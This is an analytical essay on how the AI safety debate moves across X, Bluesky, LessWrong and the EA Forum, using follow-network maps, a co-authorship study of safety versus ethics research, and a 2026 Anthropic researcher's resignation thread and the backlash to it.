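A second limitation is that the maker removed organisations and anyone with more than 300,000 followers, reasoning that people follow such accounts for all sorts of reasons. That is sensible for finding specialists, but it excludes Musk, Altman and LeCun, so the map would show only one side of LeCun's long argument with Yudkowsky.

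The analysis also leaves out anyone who stopped posting in the first months after Musk bought Twitter, because its data start in 2023. The five camps therefore describe people who were still on the site that year or joined later.

### Digg's list and the choice of starting accounts

Digg, a news site that once ranked stories by its users' votes, relaunched in 2026 as an aggregator of AI news. It follows 1,000 people in AI research, investing and media, selected from X's follow network, according to Engadget's *Digg is back again, this time to aggregate AI news*. Altman is first on the list, which also includes Musk, LeCun, Andrej Karpathy (a founding member of OpenAI), Jeff Dean (the chief scientist of Google DeepMind) and Fei-Fei Li (a former chief scientist of AI at Google Cloud).

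None of those six works mainly on AI safety. Altman and Musk have warned about the dangers of AI, but they also run companies that build it. A reader who relies on Digg will probably hear about safety mostly when people like them bring it up, although the other 994 accounts could include many safety researchers.

Digg had tried to revive its old voting system that January and gave up after two months. Engadget reports that bots had flooded the site and that its chief executive at the time admitted nobody could trust the votes and comments. Follows can be a better guide than votes if the ranking works like PageRank, because a thousand bots that nobody follows have almost no score to pass on. But relying on follows also makes Digg dependent on X. A researcher who moved to Bluesky in 2024 and built an audience there would gain nothing from it in a ranking based on X follows.

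The results also depend heavily on whose accounts a mapmaker starts with. In an invented example, 50 alignment researchers each follow 200 AI accounts. If 95 percent of those follows are spread over 1,000 other safety researchers and the rest over 1,000 AI ethics researchers, each safety researcher gets an average of 9.5 follows and each ethics researcher 0.5. A map that keeps only accounts with at least five of these follows would include almost no ethics researchers. If the mapmaker started with 50 ethics researchers who favor their own field to the same degree, the map would include almost no safety researchers.

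The map on which the OpenAI employee ranked so highly started from six well-known people, including Karpathy, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and Chris Olah, a researcher at Anthropic. Its maker repeatedly added the highest-ranked new person until there were about 200, then ranked everyone those people followed. Altman came first here too, although he wasn't one of the original six. All six finished in the top 175 of about 60,000 accounts, but they were already prominent and may have ranked about as high if the map had started from other people.

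The same ranking placed Daniel Kokotajlo around 120th and Eli Lifland around 1,150th, though both helped write the well-known scenario *AI 2027*. A gap that large suggests that the lower ranks are a poor measure of someone's importance to the safety debate.

The map's maker used only about 200 follow lists because X charges for the data, and acknowledged that people who rarely use X, such as many academics, rank too low. This is a serious problem for a study of who left X, because someone who was important on Twitter and left can end up in the same place on the map as someone who was never important there.

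According to both the rankings and Zuckerberg's remark, the heads and chief scientists of the largest AI developers are on X, and other influential AI accounts follow them there. But people seldom unfollow accounts that stop posting, so a high rank is better evidence that people once wanted to read someone's posts than that the person still writes them.

### AI accounts on Bluesky

In 2026, AI Weekly, which aggregates AI news, published a directory of 1,978 AI accounts on Bluesky. The directory sorts the accounts into seven groups and counts the follows between groups. AI Weekly chose the accounts and labels and did the counting itself.

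Scholars of AI ethics and policy lead the group of 382 accounts called "safety and policy" on the Bluesky map. On the X map, many of them would probably be in the fifth camp, among the people who want less attention paid to superintelligence. The word "safety" therefore refers largely to different people on the two maps, and the Bluesky group is weak evidence that a good part of the AI safety debate has moved there.

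The group has 31,462 follows in common with the 691 academics in the directory and 11,563 with the 126 members of the press. On those figures it looks almost three times as close to academia as to the press. But there are more than five times as many academics as journalists, so there are also far more possible follows. If each member of one group can follow each member of the other and be followed back, the shares are

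safety and policy with academia: 31,462 ÷ (2 × 382 × 691) ≈ 6%

safety and policy with the press: 11,563 ÷ (2 × 382 × 126) ≈ 12%

After this correction, the group is about twice as close to the press as to academia. If there are equally many follows in each direction, its average member follows about 41 of the academics and 15 of the journalists.

The correction probably goes a little too far. People can keep up with only so many accounts, so they don't follow twice as many academics because a directory lists twice as many. The share of a group that people follow therefore tends to fall as the group gets larger, which would make the press look closer than it is.

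Following people on Bluesky can also take little thought, because a journalist can add dozens of follows at once by accepting one starter pack of AI policy experts. Some of the 11,563 follows between the press and the policy scholars may have been made this way. They would still affect what the journalist reads, but they are poor evidence that the journalist is interested in each person.

Even so, the link to the press could affect the public debate. A reporter looking for comment on AI safety on Bluesky will easily find experts on bias, surveillance and regulation, and may not notice that people who work on loss of control are mostly absent. If those researchers joined, they would find users who tend to ridicule their concerns.

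### Who writes papers together

Social media could have caused the split between AI safety and AI ethics, or made an older division visible. Co-authorship provides a baseline because researchers can write papers together without having met on Twitter.

In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) searched 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They looked for 114 safety terms, such as "reward hacking", and 102 ethics terms, such as "algorithmic bias", and had a language model remove papers that were mainly about something else. That left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

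The 2,874 papers that matched only safety terms counted as pure safety, and the 2,959 that matched only ethics terms counted as pure ethics. Just 609 papers, or 9.5 percent of the total, matched terms from both lists.

The researchers then linked authors who had written a paper together, leaving out anyone with only one paper. Their main result is that 83.1 percent of these collaborations were within either safety or ethics. If authors had chosen co-authors regardless of field, about half would have been.

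The result is less dramatic than it sounds, partly because authors get their labels from the same papers that link them. If ten people write a safety paper, it creates 45 links between them and also pushes all ten towards the safety label. Some of the apparent preference for one's own field is therefore built into the method. Roytburg and Miller tested the result by shuffling the labels at random, but this doesn't remove the problem.

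The treatment of people who work on both subjects is also unclear. The paper reports that 73.5 percent of safety researchers' collaborations were with other safety researchers, and 68.2 percent of ethics researchers' collaborations were with other ethics researchers. For every 100 collaborations between the fields, that means about 277 within safety and 214 within ethics:

(277 + 214) ÷ (277 + 214 + 100) ≈ 83.1%

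This matches the published figure exactly and leaves no room for a third group. Yet 51 percent of the authors in the network had matched terms from both lists. Two authors with one-sided records on opposite sides can't have written a paper together, because the joint paper would have made at least one of them mixed. The calculation must therefore have assigned at least some mixed authors to a side, and the 83.1 percent depends on how it did so.

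The 51 percent figure should also be read with caution, because a safety researcher whose abstract mentions misinformation once would count as mixed even if they had never worked with anyone in ethics.

A better measure of separation is the number of steps between two researchers through shared co-authors. The table gives the share of pairs connected within three, five and seven steps.

| Steps | Two safety researchers | Two ethics researchers | One of each |
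|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.1% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| 5 | 23.6% | 15.0% | 16.9% |
| 7 | 40.0% | 29.5% | 33.8% |

If the labels had been random, 21.5 percent of mixed pairs would have been connected within five steps, so there is a real gap between the fields. But an ethics researcher was slightly more likely to be connected within five steps to a safety researcher than to another ethics researcher. Ethics research seems to consist of many small groups, while safety research is more tightly connected. By seven steps, the difference between mixed pairs and the average for pairs within a field was no longer statistically significant.

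Roytburg and Miller also argue that contact between the fields depends on a few people. The best-connected 1 percent of authors, about 46 people, were on 58 percent of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers. When Roytburg and Miller removed the 100 best-connected authors, the share of paths running through the top 1 percent fell to zero.

Much of this would happen in any network with a few very prolific authors. When the labels were randomly shuffled, the top 1 percent were still on 52.9 percent of the paths, and their share also fell to zero after the same removals. The fields rely on a small number of well-connected people, but there is only weak evidence that they do so more than other fields.

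The paper defines safety much more broadly than people did in the Twitter disputes. Its terms include "explainability", "testing" and "out-of-distribution", which refers to data unlike what a model learned from. Many authors who use these terms have never taken a position on human extinction. The paper also leaves out preprints, company reports and forum posts, which excludes much of the work by people who have. The gap between ethics researchers and the people who argue about extinction on LessWrong could be wider than the gap in these papers.

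### Whether the platforms caused the split

The co-authorship figures show that the division extends beyond social media, but they can't show whether the fields moved apart after 2022, because the study combines all six years. Roytburg and Miller attribute the division largely to separate conferences, funding and university departments. LessWrong began in 2009 and the main conference on fairness and accountability in computing began in 2018, so the two groups had their own places to meet well before Musk bought Twitter.

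The two sides also disagreed about what makes research useful, and this disagreement about methods would exist even if neither had ever posted online. Besides the familiar complaint that talk of extinction distracts from present harms, Roytburg and Miller describe an objection from the safety side that an engineer who reads that a system should be more just may not know what to change in the model or its training. Ethics researchers can answer that the fault often lies in how an organisation uses the system, which no change to the model would fix.

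Social media could still have made it worse. Bristow and colleagues say the perceived conflict affects how far people in AI development and governance trust each other and work together. If so, a public quarrel in 2023 could have prevented a joint paper in 2025. This is plausible, but nobody seems to have traced such a case.

The platforms probably reflected an existing division more than they created one. It matters more whether people on each side are now less likely to come across the other. The X map includes both people worried about extinction and people who dismiss that worry, while ethics and policy scholars lead the safety group in the Bluesky directory. The two sides may be moving to different sites, or the ethics scholars may post on both, as many academics with Bluesky accounts do.

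Deciding between these possibilities would require a map of the same people before and after October 2022, and nobody appears to have published one for the AI safety debate. The closest studies cover other groups. Peña-Fernández and colleagues tracked people who moved from Twitter to Mastodon and found that they lost many of their ties. Their connections on Mastodon were also more concentrated on a few accounts, despite its reputation as a decentralised network. Wang and colleagues found that scholars' networks on Mastodon remained far smaller than their Twitter networks, which they had often started building between 2008 and 2012.

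Ties to opponents may be the hardest to rebuild. Newcomers look first for friends and colleagues, and the accounts they start with affect whom they find next. In Quelle and colleagues' Bluesky data, academics who followed a 10-percentage-point higher share of their available Twitter contacts on the first day later made about 25 percent more follows. An AI ethics researcher who starts by following twenty colleagues will mostly find more people like them, and is unlikely to find a safety researcher she followed on Twitter only to argue with.

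Maps from before and after the move could test whether changing platforms separated the two sides. If it did, researchers who moved should have lost a larger share of their ties to opponents than to allies, while those who stayed on X should have kept both. If the sides were already divided, follows between them should have been rare in 2021. Quelle and colleagues have much of the necessary data for academics, but someone would first have to identify which academics work on AI safety and which on AI ethics. They would also have to add by hand the independent and company researchers missing from that sample.

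## One resignation in September 2026, traced across sites

A map of who follows whom can show that a researcher's posts can reach a critic, but not whether the critic answers. Finding that out requires following a single argument from site to site. The resignation Casey Newton wrote about in September 2026 is a good case because it has a clear starting time and people discussed it on X, in the press, in newsletters, on LessWrong and on the EA Forum.

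### The thread and the first replies

Jacob Coxon, 27, had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from huge amounts of text. On the evening of Tuesday 8 September, Pacific time, he announced in seven posts on X that he had left Anthropic (paddo, 2026, *I Agree With Jacob*). He wrote that both companies were "gambling with our lives" in a race to build AI that improves itself. He added that the people building it sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that they admit more fear in private than to journalists.

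Two colleagues backed him on X the same night. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, wrote "Jacob is correct here" and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent. Hubinger thought the company was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads an oversight team there, wrote in a personal capacity that more senior employees tend to be more worried. He said developers carry on regardless because of commercial incentives and the belief that they are racing against less responsible rivals. A third safety researcher at Anthropic, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

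The general press covered the story the next day, including PBS in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). Coxon had arranged an exclusive with the *Wall Street Journal* before he posted on X, according to Lambert's *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire* (2026), a post in the newsletter Interconnects.

By 9 September the post had more than 115 million views, according to Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026). It had 169 million on 13 September and 173 million on 25 September. About two thirds of the views came in roughly the first day, and nearly all came in the first five days. Someone who scrolls past a post three times may count as three views, so the commentators who treated views as people were mistaken.

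Critics were already accusing AI companies of exaggerating the danger to raise their valuations and to invite rules that would protect them from competitors. Coxon told Axios that he had left before any of his equity vested, so he had nothing to gain from a higher valuation. He was two months short of vesting. This answers the accusation fairly well for him but not for Hubinger and Marks, who still worked at Anthropic, although telling the public that the company had no plan for controlling its future product was an odd way for them to promote it.

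Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also responded, saying he agreed with Coxon "much more than" he disagreed, and published a plan under which the company would keep building. paddo concludes from this that the disagreement was never about the facts. That may be true of Coxon and Amodei, but plenty of other people disputed the facts.

### Why AI insiders were on X to answer

*Elon Musk's X is the AI community group chat* (Fischer and Mills, 2026), published two days after the thread, describes X as a place where the people who make AI news also debate it, explain it and sometimes break it. New models, papers, job changes and technical disputes tend to appear there before the press reports them. Researchers at Chinese AI companies have begun using X to reach readers abroad.

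More executives are joining X too. Jensen Huang opened his account in July 2026 with a post in favour of open models, and Apple's new chief executive, John Ternus, has joined since. Live technology shows on X have small audiences by television standards, but they reach the viewers advertisers and companies want. OpenAI bought one of them, TBPN, for a rumoured "low hundreds of millions".

X is still not the biggest network. By January 2026, Threads had widened its lead in daily phone users to 141.5 million against X's 125 million, and people who follow AI closely are a tiny part of X's users. Fischer and Mills also doubt that Musk deserves the credit. AI researchers were an influential group on Twitter long before he bought it, and when ChatGPT came out a month after the purchase, the people who would compete over it were already following each other.

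This helps explain why Hubinger and Marks could answer publicly, under their own names, within hours. It also affected what the public heard. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes three researchers by name, all of whom had posted on X. A reporter could easily have missed a researcher who replied to Coxon only on Bluesky, where users tend to ridicule warnings about superintelligence.

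### What people disputed

Some journalists objected that Coxon offered no evidence. Fortune (2026) wrote that the thread contained no emails, screenshots or specific incidents, named no leader who should resign and proposed no law. The article cited the technology journalist Taylor Lorenz, who accused Coxon of "vagueposting". Axios took the warnings seriously but said they were impossible to validate.

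The objection is fair against the claim that the companies are behaving irresponsibly, because that claim needs examples. It is weaker against the claim that people inside the companies believe AI could kill everyone. The best evidence for that is people inside saying so, and Hubinger and Marks did within hours. Few of the replies that journalists quoted addressed the separate question of whether that belief is justified.

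On 10 September, Lambert published a lengthy newsletter post that linked to both Coxon's and Hubinger's posts. Lambert argued that the probability of complete extinction is too low to be worth discussing, but that cyberattacks on infrastructure and biological risks are well worth debating. Lambert gave Hubinger credit for at least writing "kill all humans", since many people who talk about existential risk mean quite different things by it.

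The deeper disagreement was over recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do more and more of the work of building better AI systems. In Lambert's summary, people who expect this argue that progress is very fast, that it already depends heavily on AI tools, and that those tools are superhuman in some subjects, such as mathematics. They conclude that AI will improve itself until it is superhuman at everything that matters. Lambert replied that people still have to build the models and decide how to divide a company's resources, and that models remain poor at intuition and creativity however good they become at mathematics and code.

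A standard formula from computing shows how much depends on the human part:

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (human share + AI share ÷ speed-up of the AI share)

Suppose, with invented figures, that AI does 80 percent of the research work, 20 times as fast as people would. The whole process then runs about 4.2 times as fast, or 1 ÷ (0.2 + 0.04). Even infinitely fast AI could raise that only to 5. If the human share falls to 5 percent, the ceiling rises to 20, and at zero there is no ceiling of this kind. Lambert expects the human share to remain a serious constraint, while the researchers who fear a runaway process expect it to keep shrinking. People could measure that share and argue about it productively.

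Lambert's readers could reach Hubinger's post with one click, but people who read Hubinger on X would have seen no sign of the objection unless someone there linked to it.

### The copy on LessWrong

Joseph Miller copied the text of the thread's opening posts into a Quick Take on LessWrong, with a link to the original (Miller, in *Joseph Miller's Shortform*). Miller organises protests for PauseAI UK, a group that wants AI development halted. The Quick Take also contained an appeal to staff at AI companies to resign and start a "social cascade" that would make taking part in the race shameful.

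The comments were about how far the news had travelled. One member had heard the resignation mentioned on the morning news of France's leading news radio station, which usually covers politics and economics. Another, who lived far from the San Francisco Bay Area, thought forum members underestimated how much ordinary young people hate AI and the companies behind it. The commenter wrote that these people might talk about data centres and the environment, but they would support a pause without needing to be persuaded that AI will kill them. Neither comment addressed Lambert's kind of objection.

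Campaigners had already tried an alliance of this sort. In another Quick Take, Miller announced a joint protest with Pull the Plug, an organisation mainly concerned with present harms of AI. PauseAI UK kept its own sign-up page and demands so that its message about future systems would stay distinct. Miller had found that people in AI safety like such coalitions in theory but have misgivings once a real one is proposed, and one member replied with a worry that this one would backfire. The two groups marched together despite the division between safety and ethics that shows up in co-authorship.

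Miller's page also shows how indirectly text can move between sites. The British member of parliament Iqbal Mohamed wrote in the newspaper *The National* that in December 2025 colleagues had thought a debate on AI safety premature, and that nine months later "that argument is dead". PauseAI UK posted the passage on X, and Miller brought it from there to LessWrong.

### Why this thread and not the earlier ones

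Politicians responded within about 48 hours. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell", Senator Bernie Sanders was working on a bill to pause AI development, and a former British Treasury minister asked for an international treaty on superintelligence. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compared this with the response to earlier warnings with much the same content. Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024, which said that safety had taken second place to "shiny products", drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma's resignation from Anthropic in February 2026 drew about a million views in two days. In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies, some of them very senior, signed a letter asking the US government to support ways of pacing development, but it had no comparable effect.

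Coxon's thread shows that an argument can get from X to national politics in two days, but not how often this happens. Even Lichtenberg's list leaves out resignation posts that went unnoticed, because nobody wrote about them.

Lichtenberg's main explanation is public anger about data centres. Polls showed opinion on data centres split three ways until February and March 2026, when a majority turned against them. By September, 64 percent of respondents in one survey didn't think building them quickly was good, and 77 percent worried about their electricity bills. This fits both the LessWrong commenter's remark about young people and Lambert's image of a damp field that had dried out by the time someone struck a match. But the polls Lichtenberg cites are about data centres, and a person can resent a higher electricity bill without fearing extinction.

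Several other things differed. Coxon had a newspaper exclusive and the public support of colleagues who had not resigned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, appeared on Joe Rogan's popular podcast the same day. X had changed how it ranks posts since Sharma's resignation. One success and a handful of comparisons are too few to show which of these mattered most.

Luck may have played a large part. Lichtenberg describes information cascades, in which people stop relying on their own judgement because so many others have already made up their minds. Suppose people decide one after another whether to believe a warning, and each has a private hunch that is right two times in three. If the first two agree, the third copies them even against a contrary hunch, because two hunches outweigh one, and everyone after that does the same. If the first two disagree, their hunches cancel out and the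 next two start afresh. The chance that a given pair are both right is 4/9, and that both are wrong 1/9, so one cascade in five leads to the wrong answer, however many people join it.

The size of Coxon's audience is thus no evidence that he is right. Agreement from Hubinger, Marks and Benton is better evidence than any number of reposts, because they had their own knowledge of the company. Its strength depends on how independently they formed their opinions. Lambert argues that people at the leading AI companies, Anthropic especially, live amid an almost "religious energy" that distorts their forecasts. If so, agreement among three colleagues is weaker evidence than it would be among strangers.

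### The backlash, and who was behind it

Critics on X soon turned to Coxon himself and the organisations around him. Some went through details of his account and personal life. Lambert, who disagreed with Coxon about extinction, called this scapegoating. Others attacked effective altruism, or METR, which evaluates AI models. The White House account reposted a Pentagon account's statement that America wants "Americanism, not effective altruism", and President Trump posted that fears of AI taking over the world were a hoax.

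On 25 September the newsletter Model Republic published *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026). Johnston collected more than 10,000 tweets through keyword searches, with the help of AI tools, and identified dozens of accounts promoting the criticism. Johnston sorted their posts into nine lines of attack, including claims that effective altruism is a "doomer cult", that AI safety is tied to the "woke left", and that existing liability law makes new regulation unnecessary. All nine had been around for some time, but they rose sharply just after Coxon's resignation and an essay by Amodei on pacing AI development.

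Johnston concludes that accounts tied to the White House, the AI industry and its political operatives produced and amplified much of the criticism. They include the industry-backed advocacy groups Leading The Future and Innovation Council Action, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, which funds some of this advocacy, and the *All-In* podcast. Johnston clearly takes a side, welcoming the growing concern about AI and treating the criticism as an attempt to squash regulation, but grants that well-funded groups promote the safety side too and that any powerful interest group deserves scepticism.

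The data show that accounts with industry ties posted a lot of this criticism, which is a narrower conclusion than the article draws. Johnston picked the accounts because they were promoting the criticism, so the sample can't show what share of all the criticism on X came from them. Measuring that would take a random sample of critical posts, or a count of how many people saw each one. The timing is also weak evidence of coordination, since a thread with more than 100 million views would set off a burst of criticism even if the critics had never spoken to each other. Some of the heaviest posters, including Brian Roemmele and Mike Adams, had no known industry ties. A few critics on the left dismissed safety fears as industry hype, and one of them, Jim Stewartson, is unlikely to have been following the same plan as Andreessen Horowitz.

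Other writers made the opposite accusation. On 15 September, the AI researcher Goertzel (2026) argued in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* that Coxon had feared AI long before he joined either company, and had timed his announcement with help from an effective altruist network. At the end of October, Wang (2026) alleged in *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, published in the student newspaper *The Stanford Review*, a premeditated campaign by effective altruists, through political committees, charities and research groups, to win public support for a government-imposed slowdown.

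Goertzel's point about Coxon's past matters because, if Coxon already believed AI might kill everyone when he was hired, outsiders can learn less from his resignation about what he saw at work. The point has no bearing on Hubinger's estimate or on whether the danger is real. Lambert suspected that Coxon had told AI safety groups about his plan in group chats and asked them to spread the word, but this was a guess, and Lambert considered it normal practice. He thought Coxon had coordinated opportunistically with the media and that nobody involved expected the result. That seems about right, and it seems equally true of the other side, where people with shared interests and existing contacts also saw an opening and used it.

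By then, much of the argument was about who was paying whom. LeCun's quarrel with the AI companies had similarly turned to motives in 2023.

### Advice on the EA Forum not to argue

In mid-September an EA Forum member who had handled communications for a union, and for a mayor during the pandemic, posted a Quick Take, listed under the forum's *AI safety* topic, on how to respond to the attacks. The member advised the organisations to answer each accusation once, link to that answer afterwards and stop explaining, because every rebuttal repeats the charge to people who hadn't heard it. They should concede whatever is true. Ideally someone from outside AI safety would defend them, preferably a person who had disagreed with them in public. They could ignore attacks on people's spouses and private lives, since ordinary readers would find such attacks unfair. Above all, the member wrote, nobody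 should quote a hostile post to rebut it, because that spreads the attack.

This is sound advice about X. But a critic with an honest objection, such as Goertzel's about Coxon's history, would get one prepared statement and no conversation, while the forum members best able to reply discussed the matter among themselves.

Some forum members questioned Anthropic and their community's ties to it, although some accounts on X treated effective altruists and Anthropic as a single interest. Around the time of the resignation, one member wrote that their instinct was to distrust Anthropic for driving the race, and asked whether it had ever slowed AI development more than it had sped it up. In early October, another wrote that outsiders can't make sense of a community that fears AI yet has close links to one of the leading companies building it. That member wanted a survey of what effective altruists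 think of Anthropic, or at least a good public explanation, but suspected that the survey would be a minefield.
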